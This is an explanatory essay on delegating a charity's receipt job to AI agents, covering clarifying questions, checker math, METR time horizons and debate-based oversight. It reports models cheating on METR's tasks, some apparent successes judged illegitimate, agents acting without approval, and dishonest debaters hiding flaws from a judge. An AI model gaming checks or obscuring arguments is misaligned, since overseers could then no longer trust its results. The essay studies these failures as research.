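A person who can't think of every relevant fact can let the agent ask. *Ambig-SWE* tested this on 500 software faults under three conditions: a full description, a vague summary, and a vague summary with the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user; it had the full description and answered only from the information it was given about the fault. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description performance, while Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of the six models, reached 54%.

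These gains came from runs in which the instructions required the agent to ask questions. When models could choose whether to ask, most rarely did. With instructions that invited questions if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the vague summaries. Telling it that success depended on having all the details cut this to 18%, and it then asked needlessly about only 3% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of the three wordings tested.

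The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a real manager would be less patient than GPT-4o. Still, someone who wants an agent to ask questions should tell it to, which is easy to do. Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents that took consequential actions without asking as about agents that asked needless questions.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. *Asking What Matters* trained a small model, Clariti, to ask for information that affects success and that a user could plausibly supply. For example, a user can answer "Which Python version?" but usually not "What is the optimal version?" In a test on 250 faults, the agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full description. GPT-5's questions raised the rate to 35.6%, at 5.1 questions per fault, and Clariti's raised it to 36.8%, at 3.0. The two success rates differ by only three faults, so the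 smaller number of questions is the more convincing result. When the researchers removed the training reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions.

The best time for an agent to ask for missing information depends on what is missing. Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

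| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | Supplied after 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint (software repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value early. Supplying it after 30% of the work gave a success rate of 0.50, and by 70% it no longer helped. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly. Supplying a missing constraint helped even near the end, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on at most a few dozen combinations of task and model, so the trends are more reliable than the exact values.

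Agents that do ask tend to ask too late. In 300 further sessions on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is odd because every task had something missing, though some of the gaps were harmless.

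An AI system can look at the available material first and still ask its questions early. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

### Approving the plan or approving the action

A person can also wait for the agent's plan and correct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The six simulated tasks included paying off a credit card, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could add, delete, edit or split the steps of the plan, while others had to accept it. Within each of these groups, some approved or corrected each action as the agent carried out the plan and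 others let it run, making four groups in total.

Participants who got involved could fix flawed plans and execution errors, and the results improved. But on some tasks their involvement could make the plan worse, and it took considerable mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions. It did not make their trust more accurate either. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as accurate when a participant trusted one that experts had given full marks or distrusted one that experts had marked down, and they judged trust in the execution similarly. They suspect that plausible-looking plans misled people. Current models write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so there are probably fewer flaws to catch, though the remaining ones may be harder to see. Agents often depart from their stated plans, so approving a plan achieves little unless software makes the agent follow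 it.

People may care more about approving particular actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email, to complete five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

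The students most wanted the agent to ask before acting when the task was sending an email. This wish averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused in case there was something to add or leave out.

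Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. They suggest that the regret comes more from actions that are irreversible and visible to other people than from high stakes. Students' average wish for approval was only 2.40 for the assignment check, even though it had higher stakes.

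That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the agent only identified the file and left the submission to the student. The email was also rated least successful (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes. Still, the objection to an unseen email was unanimous, which matters for the charity because its agent is about to send 12,000 unseen emails.

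### What the charity should write

The manager should state a fact if the agent can't find it in the records or on a public website, if a wrong guess would look right, and if the mistake would be costly. Four facts pass that test:

> Get correct receipts to every donor by 15 January.
>
> 1. The meal at the spring dinner was worth $40. Only the rest of the ticket price counts as a gift.
> 2. If the donor database and the bank statements differ on whether a gift arrived, go by the bank statements.
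> 3. Each receipt is for one taxpayer. Never merge two people because they share a surname and an address.
> 4. Send nothing until I have approved the totals and seen a sample of the receipts.
>
> Before you change anything, look through the records and ask me up to five questions about anything that could affect an amount.

She can let the agent decide the order of the work, how to spot misspelled duplicates, which software to use for filling in the receipts and how many emails to send in each batch. She doesn't need to list the refunds, which are in the bank statements, or supply the official wording, which is on the tax authority's website. She can check that wording against the original when she sees the sample. She can decide what the thank-you note should say once she has a draft to look at.

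Because many users report ignored instructions, she shouldn't rely on the text alone for the fourth fact. She can keep the email account disconnected until she has approved the receipts, so that the system can't send anything if it misreads a sentence.

She asks for questions because her list may be incomplete. If she forgets to list the dinner, an agent that has looked through the payments has a reasonable chance of asking why 200 people paid the same amount on the same evening in spring.

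## How reliable is a long task when every subtask is checked?

Even with a clear specification and a sensible plan, the charity's job can fail because the agent gets one step wrong. Suppose each of *s* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The job then succeeds with probability *p*ˢ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish a 10-step job without an error 60% of the time, but a 100-step job only 0.6% of the time.

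Now add a checker that catches a share *d* of the wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends whatever it rejects back for another attempt. Each attempt can end in three ways. It is right and passes, with probability *p*. It is wrong and passes anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Or the checker rejects it and the agent tries again with the same odds. Only the first two outcomes finish the step, so the chance that an accepted step is right is:

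```
p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))
```

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.9, this comes to about 99.5%. The gain over 95% looks small for one step but compounds over a long job.

| Steps | No checker | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 59% | 95% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 59% |

To stay equally reliable on a job ten times as long, the checker can miss only about a tenth as many errors.

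With a checker that catches 90% of errors, 100 accepted steps take only about 105 attempts. Real checkers also reject some good work, but this lowers reliability much less than missing errors does. If the checker wrongly rejected 10% of right results, the success rate over 100 steps would fall from 59% to 56%, and the job would take about 116 attempts.

The placement of the checks matters much more. If the same 90% checker were used only on the finished 100-step job, and the whole job were rerun whenever it found a fault, the accepted result would be right only 5.6% of the time and would take about 950 steps of work on average. Complete runs are so rarely right that most of the ones that pass the check contain errors it missed.

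Multiplying the subtasks' success rates is too pessimistic when an error in one subtask doesn't affect the others. If each of the charity's 12,000 receipts has a 99.99% chance of being right, there is only a 30% chance that all of them are. But the expected number of wrong receipts is about one, and the manager can reissue it. A mistake in the template or in the rule for dinner tickets would spoil hundreds of receipts, so those shared steps need the strictest checks.

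### A million steps without an error

A system can also catch errors by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

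MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. It sends a language model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the resulting position.
2. It discards a reply that is too long or in the wrong format. Both are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It repeats the question and counts matching replies until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes.
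4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call, which makes the next move.

To work out how often the vote goes right, assume the right answer, with probability *p*, competes against a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*, and that sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely. A step therefore succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), and all *s* steps succeed with probability:

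```
(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)
```

Suppose the model gets 99% of single moves right. With *k* = 1, it accepts the first answer. The chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero with *k* = 1 or *k* = 2. With *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of finishing the puzzle, which takes slightly more than a million steps, is 34%. With *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of finishing is 99%. By the checker formula, voting with *k* = 3 at this accuracy is as good as a checker that catches 99.99% of errors.

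The margin *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable, but only if each call does very little. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies rarely do. By the paper's formulas, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the puzzle more than 10,000 times as expensive at 99% accuracy.

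Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models on a sample of moves. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, was cheaper still, at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. With *k* = 3, the run needed at least 3.1 million replies, and it solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, also emphasizes that small models gave the best reliability for the money.

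### Who planned the million steps?

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the decomposition and the strategy. They defined each step as one move and put the same rule in every prompt: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. This rule determines every move, so the model never had to plan. They did this to separate carrying out clear instructions from coming up with ideas about how to solve a problem.

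MAKER is therefore closer to fine-grained prompting, repeated a million times by software, than to delegating a goal. Its success shows that a weak model can carry out a very long plan if the plan is right and each step has one recognizable answer, but not that the model could have found the plan.

Because the strategy was known, the researchers could also compute the right answer to every step, which let them measure *p* before choosing *k*. The charity manager has no such answers. She could estimate the error rate by checking a sample of matched gifts by hand, but she would learn little about rare errors from a small sample.

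In a preliminary extension, other model calls proposed ways to split a problem and voted on the proposals. With gpt-4.1-mini, this system scored 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit numbers. Here the model chose the split itself, but the task was arithmetic, where a good split is easy to describe and there is one right answer.

### When errors repeat

Voting depends on the model making different mistakes each time. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, but the sample was too small to rule out rare repeated errors. If the model usually failed on one particular move in every 100,000, the sample would probably contain none of those moves, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

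More votes make a step less reliable when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and one wrong answer has the other 60%, voting with *k* = 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time, and *k* = 4 lowers that to 16%.

The full run came close to this problem at step 10,241, where the right answer won after 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies treated the first number as the top disk, so they put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The published examples include two wrong answers that made this illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently. They counted as separate candidates, so the votes for the move were split.

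Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. It had less effect on the average error rate because there were few long replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Retries have the same weakness. Suppose an agent always gets 95 of its 100 steps right and always gets the other five wrong. Its average is 95%, but the checker formula gives those five steps no chance of success. If the checker misses one error in ten at random and the agent may retry without limit, a wrong answer will eventually get through on all five. A cap on retries, like the one in the VAT pilot, at least turns such a step into a reported failure. For the charity, an agent that treats a dinner ticket as entirely a gift would probably repeat that error on every retry and in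 every vote.

A checker that runs on the same model and works from the same brief may share the agent's blind spots, so a catch rate measured on randomly planted errors could overstate how many of the agent's own errors it catches. A person checking the totals may have different blind spots, but their catch rate can fall as their workload grows.

Voting and retries also don't correct errors in the plan. If the plan has an 80% chance of being right, and its steps have a 95% chance of all being right, the job succeeds about 76% of the time. Perfect checks on the steps would raise that only to 80%. Checks on individual steps can also miss information that one step fails to pass to the next. Each Hanoi position contains everything the next call needs, but the worker that merged a married couple's records passed on a result that looked complete and didn't state the assumption behind it. For some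 goals, nobody can state a usable check.

### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

Most subtasks are much larger than one move of a disk. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures task length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the human. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can score the results.

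Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's results with the same multiplication as *p*ˢ. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human, called a constant hazard. The 50% horizon is then like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and splitting the task into smaller pieces doesn't change that chance unless someone checks them. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

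Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists 80% horizons taken from METR's data file in October 2026. All of them are shorter than a constant hazard rate would imply.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 1.6 h | 0.8 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 1.9 h | 1.1 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3.9 h | 1.2 h |
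| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 2.1 h | 1.5 h |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 1.8 h | 0.9 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 3.1 h |

METR added the value for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, in May 2026. Its uncertainty range runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours and so includes the constant-hazard figure, but all six models err in the same direction. (They were not six independent tests, since the models attempted largely the same tasks.)

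Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means a constant hazard, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which means the hazard falls. With that value, a 17.4-hour horizon implies 2.6 hours at 80%, closer to the reported 3.1. At 99% it implies less than a minute, compared with 15 minutes under a constant hazard. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives values about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve.

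*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish a falling hazard, which would suggest that an agent becomes safer to trust the further it gets into a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if every task had its own constant hazard, the difficult ones would drop out first, and the combined curve would look as if the hazard were falling. Running each task several times gives better evidence. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs by five frontier models in METR's older data provides evidence against a falling hazard, though it relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

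For someone who relies on retries, the differences between tasks matter more than the shape of the curve. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps on the tasks with mixed results, but on those the agent always fails, a checker can only keep rejecting the work.

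### How far to trust the newer readings

METR warns that the tasks behind these figures don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take humans that long, according to Metavert. In June 2026, METR couldn't produce a dependable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

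Cheating also undermines the checker formula, which assumes that errors get past the checker by chance. Metavert reports a METR finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes can be meaningless for an agent that looks for ways to satisfy the check.

Errors in the human completion times also shift the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

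METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models are weaker on work that requires judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. None of these tasks is bookkeeping, so neither finding provides a figure for the charity's work, but both suggest that published horizons are optimistic for messy jobs.

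### How small to make the subtasks

If a job exactly as long as an agent's 50% horizon is split into ten equal subtasks with no checks, its chance of success stays at 50% when the hazard is constant. The chance falls to about 18% if short tasks fail as often as Hamilton's curve implies, because ten short tasks then carry more risk than one long one. Checking every subtask with a checker that catches 90% of errors raises these figures to 93% and 83%. A single check of the whole job, with the same catch rate and a full rerun whenever it finds an error, would give 91%.

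Splitting a job of this length doesn't necessarily make the result more reliable. Its main advantages are that a retry repeats only a tenth of the work and that a small result is often easier to check. On a job ten times longer, with a constant hazard, splitting raises reliability from about 1% with one check at the end to 39% with ten checked subtasks.

Making short subtasks shorter may also gain little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons for 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for them barely changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If so, splitting a 30-minute subtask into ten 3-minute ones would create ten steps, each nearly as likely to fail as the original subtask. In the charity's plan, the step that totals each donor's gifts is probably small enough already, because a script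 can check every total at once.

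## Can every goal be split into parts that can be checked?

A script can check every donor's total because "the right total" has an exact meaning. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule, called contract-first decomposition, under which a delegator hands over a subtask only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the subtask until every part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated software test.

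Much of the charity's job can be split into parts that can be checked. Nobody can verify "correct receipts" directly, but the manager can split that goal into the amount, the official wording and the donor's name. The amount can be split again into gifts, refunds and dinner tickets, which a script can compare with the bank statements. The wording only needs to be compared with the tax authority's text.

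A program could check that the thank-you note has a greeting, a sentence about the charity's year and a closing line, but not whether the note as a whole sounds sincere. Finding duplicate donors is also hard to check, though less obviously. It splits into small questions about whether two records belong to the same person, which no script can answer with certainty. Splitting these further gives questions a script can answer, such as whether the names, addresses or bank accounts match, but those answers don't settle whether there is one person or two.

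Tomašev and colleagues allow a delegator to assign such parts to people. They also exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from the procedure, since checking could take more effort than the task is worth. They propose the rule without testing it, so it's unclear how often real goals split into checkable parts.

There is also a logical gap. Suppose a goal splits into *n* parts, and part *i* has the acceptance criterion *c*ᵢ. If every result passes a reliable check, the delegator knows that all the criteria hold. To conclude that the goal has been met, she needs one more fact:

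```
if c1 and c2 and ... and cn all hold, then the goal is met
```

Checking the parts does not establish this, and it is often harder to check than any of them.

### Two donors with the same name

Suppose two of the charity's donors are called Susan Clark. One gave $200 in March, and the other gave $450 in November. They live in different towns. The agent decides that they are one person who moved, and merges their records. The merged record holds $650 in gifts and both email addresses, so each woman gets a receipt for $650. Both receipts are wrong, and every check passes:

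| Subtask | Check | Result for the merged record |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate records | No name appears twice | Pass: one Susan Clark remains |
| Match gifts to bank statements | Every gift has a matching deposit | Pass: $200 and $450 both match |
| Total the gifts per donor | All totals together equal the deposits | Pass: $650 = $200 + $450 |
| Compare receipts with gift records | Each receipt shows its record's total | Pass: $650 on both |
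| Send the emails | Every address on file received a receipt | Pass: both addresses did |

Comparing totals with the bank can't expose this mistake, because the gifts add up to the same sum however the agent groups them. The manager's instruction not to merge people who share a surname and an address doesn't prevent it either, since these two people have different addresses. Her instruction that each receipt must be for one taxpayer covers the case, but nobody turned it into a check.

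Four causes could produce the same failure, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | How it could lead to the wrong merge | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing subtask | The plan includes merging records but not confirming that each merged record belongs to one person | Asking how the goal could fail even if every check passed |
| A criterion that misses the purpose | "No name appears twice" counts a wrong merge as a success | Running the check on a result known to be wrong |
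| Mismatched assumptions between parts | One worker merges records as suggestions for review, and the next treats them as final | Stating with each result what the worker assumed |
| An error shared by worker and checker | A checker running on the same model also concludes that Susan Clark moved | Using other evidence or a different kind of checker |

A second AI checker of the same kind would help with none of these, because it would compare the same totals. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become correlated when delegators rely on too narrow a range of agents.

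A script could flag every merged record that contains gifts from more than one bank account, but it would also flag people who had changed banks, so someone would have to look at each case. If the agent had merged a few hundred records, the manager could read them all in an afternoon. She could also add two invented donors with the same name to a copy of the database before the job starts and see whether any check fails, though none of the checks in the first table would.

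### Can small judgements add up to a large one?

Before anyone used language models as agents, researchers were asking how far goals can be split. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can make hard judgements by combining many small ones, each made while seeing only a little of the problem. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a version of it on Roger Ebert's film reviews.

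An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others had to assume the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was. Contract-first decomposition leaves this inference from the subclaims to the main claim unchecked. An argument passed only if every step passed.

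Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought picked the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and other settings gave 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

Ought then examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one of these settings. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims covered that difference. The other expert couldn't point out the gap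 because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was nothing to quote.

The procedure also rejected true claims. In six of the 12 cases that Ought examined, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, a review can describe an innovative film for two paragraphs without calling it innovative. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, and the experiment was small and exploratory. A strict contract-first rule would similarly hold back work that an agent could do well but that nobody can write a precise check for.

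In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to summarise books in parts. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. The researchers estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

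People who had read the books then rated the final summaries out of 7. According to OpenAI, 5% received a 6, similar to the average score for human-written summaries, and 15% received a 5. Wu and colleagues report that the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, without explaining why she mattered to the book.

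These ratings are out of date, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and current models can take in a whole book. But someone judging a summary of chapter 2 still can't know which of the chapter's details will matter in chapter 30. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

Splitting doesn't supply missing knowledge either. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) examined factual questions that need several steps, such as when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first shop. It attributes about 67% of the inconsistent answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to gaps in knowledge that splitting the question couldn't repair. Likewise, if nothing in the charity's files distinguishes the two Susan Clarks, splitting the task further won't help, and someone will have to ask them.

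### When nobody can find the flaw

An agent might also split a claim in a way that hides a mistake. Researchers have studied this most closely in debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with code review. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function gives a wrong result. They narrow the dispute to which version of a software library is in use, which the person can check without understanding the rest of the change.

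In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a way to defeat this narrowing, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A simplified example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those 1,000 claims is false. Both debaters know this, but neither can tell which one it is, because no known method factors such numbers efficiently. A judge who checks one claim at random will almost certainly find it correct.

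Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to recognise that particular trick. They were more worried that, in their experiments with human debaters, they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses many relevant subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, at least one of ten such subclaims will be false 99.9% of the time, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

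They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless there are many flaws. If one of 1,000 subclaims is wrong and that ruins the conclusion, checking 20 at random finds the error 2% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the subclaims are wrong, 20 random checks find a flaw in a failed argument about 88% of the time.

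The charity's agent isn't trying to hide anything, but random checks can miss honest mistakes just as easily. If the manager reads 20 of the 12,000 receipts at random, she has about a 0.3% chance of seeing one of the two that went to a Susan Clark, and even then it would look normal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing which system has to find the flaw. In their design, one system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimate too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points only when the estimate is wrong in the direction the prover named.

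Suppose the prover makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the next round's error is at most 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so it gets very little reward for hiding the flaw.

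Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing than the prover. But the computing required in their proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

An honest prover must also meet a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because it takes many bad studies to overturn it. But if a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, then ρ = *q*, because the separate chances of error can add up. The method takes less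 effort than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than *q*. It is therefore poorly suited to the claim that all 12,000 receipts are right, and better suited to the claim that nearly all of them are.

If the prover can't find a stable decomposition, the method rejects its claim even when the claim is true. The prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims correctly. Even then, an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ with *d* levels of splitting, or 1/4,096 of a point with ρ = 4 and five levels. The reward for honesty could therefore be weak in practice. These are theorems about idealised systems, and such arguments are difficult to check. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and fixed in a revision dated July 2026.

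Debate also has a problem that better scoring wouldn't fix. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters can still disclose information they shouldn't. For example, two systems could settle every dispute about the receipts correctly but reveal donors' home addresses in the process.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

Contract-first decomposition should work best in software, where automated tests provide exact criteria. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with human review of the code. On a small set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38% (plus or minus 19 points) when judged by tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood.

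That comparison covered one model, and METR did the reviewing itself. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turned an approval rate of 34% into a score of 50%.

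After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In other cases, the change had passed the tests even though it broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

The 68% figure suggests that even experts have no precise standard for acceptable code. But strict reviewing does not fully explain the gap, because METR found very similar results with a looser standard, which counted a change as successful if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard.

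The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found basic design flaws and signs that its material had leaked into models' training data. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. Some descriptions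 left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

According to OpenAI, many of these faults arose because open-source developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussion, rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do. The charity could make the same mistake by reusing a script written to check last year's receipts.

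An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, then AI agents investigated each one, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one separately. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the agents and the researcher who supervised them. The largest difference was over tests that covered too little, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Ought's judges had struggled with a similar problem, because they also had to notice what was missing.

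## What happened when whole projects were handed over?

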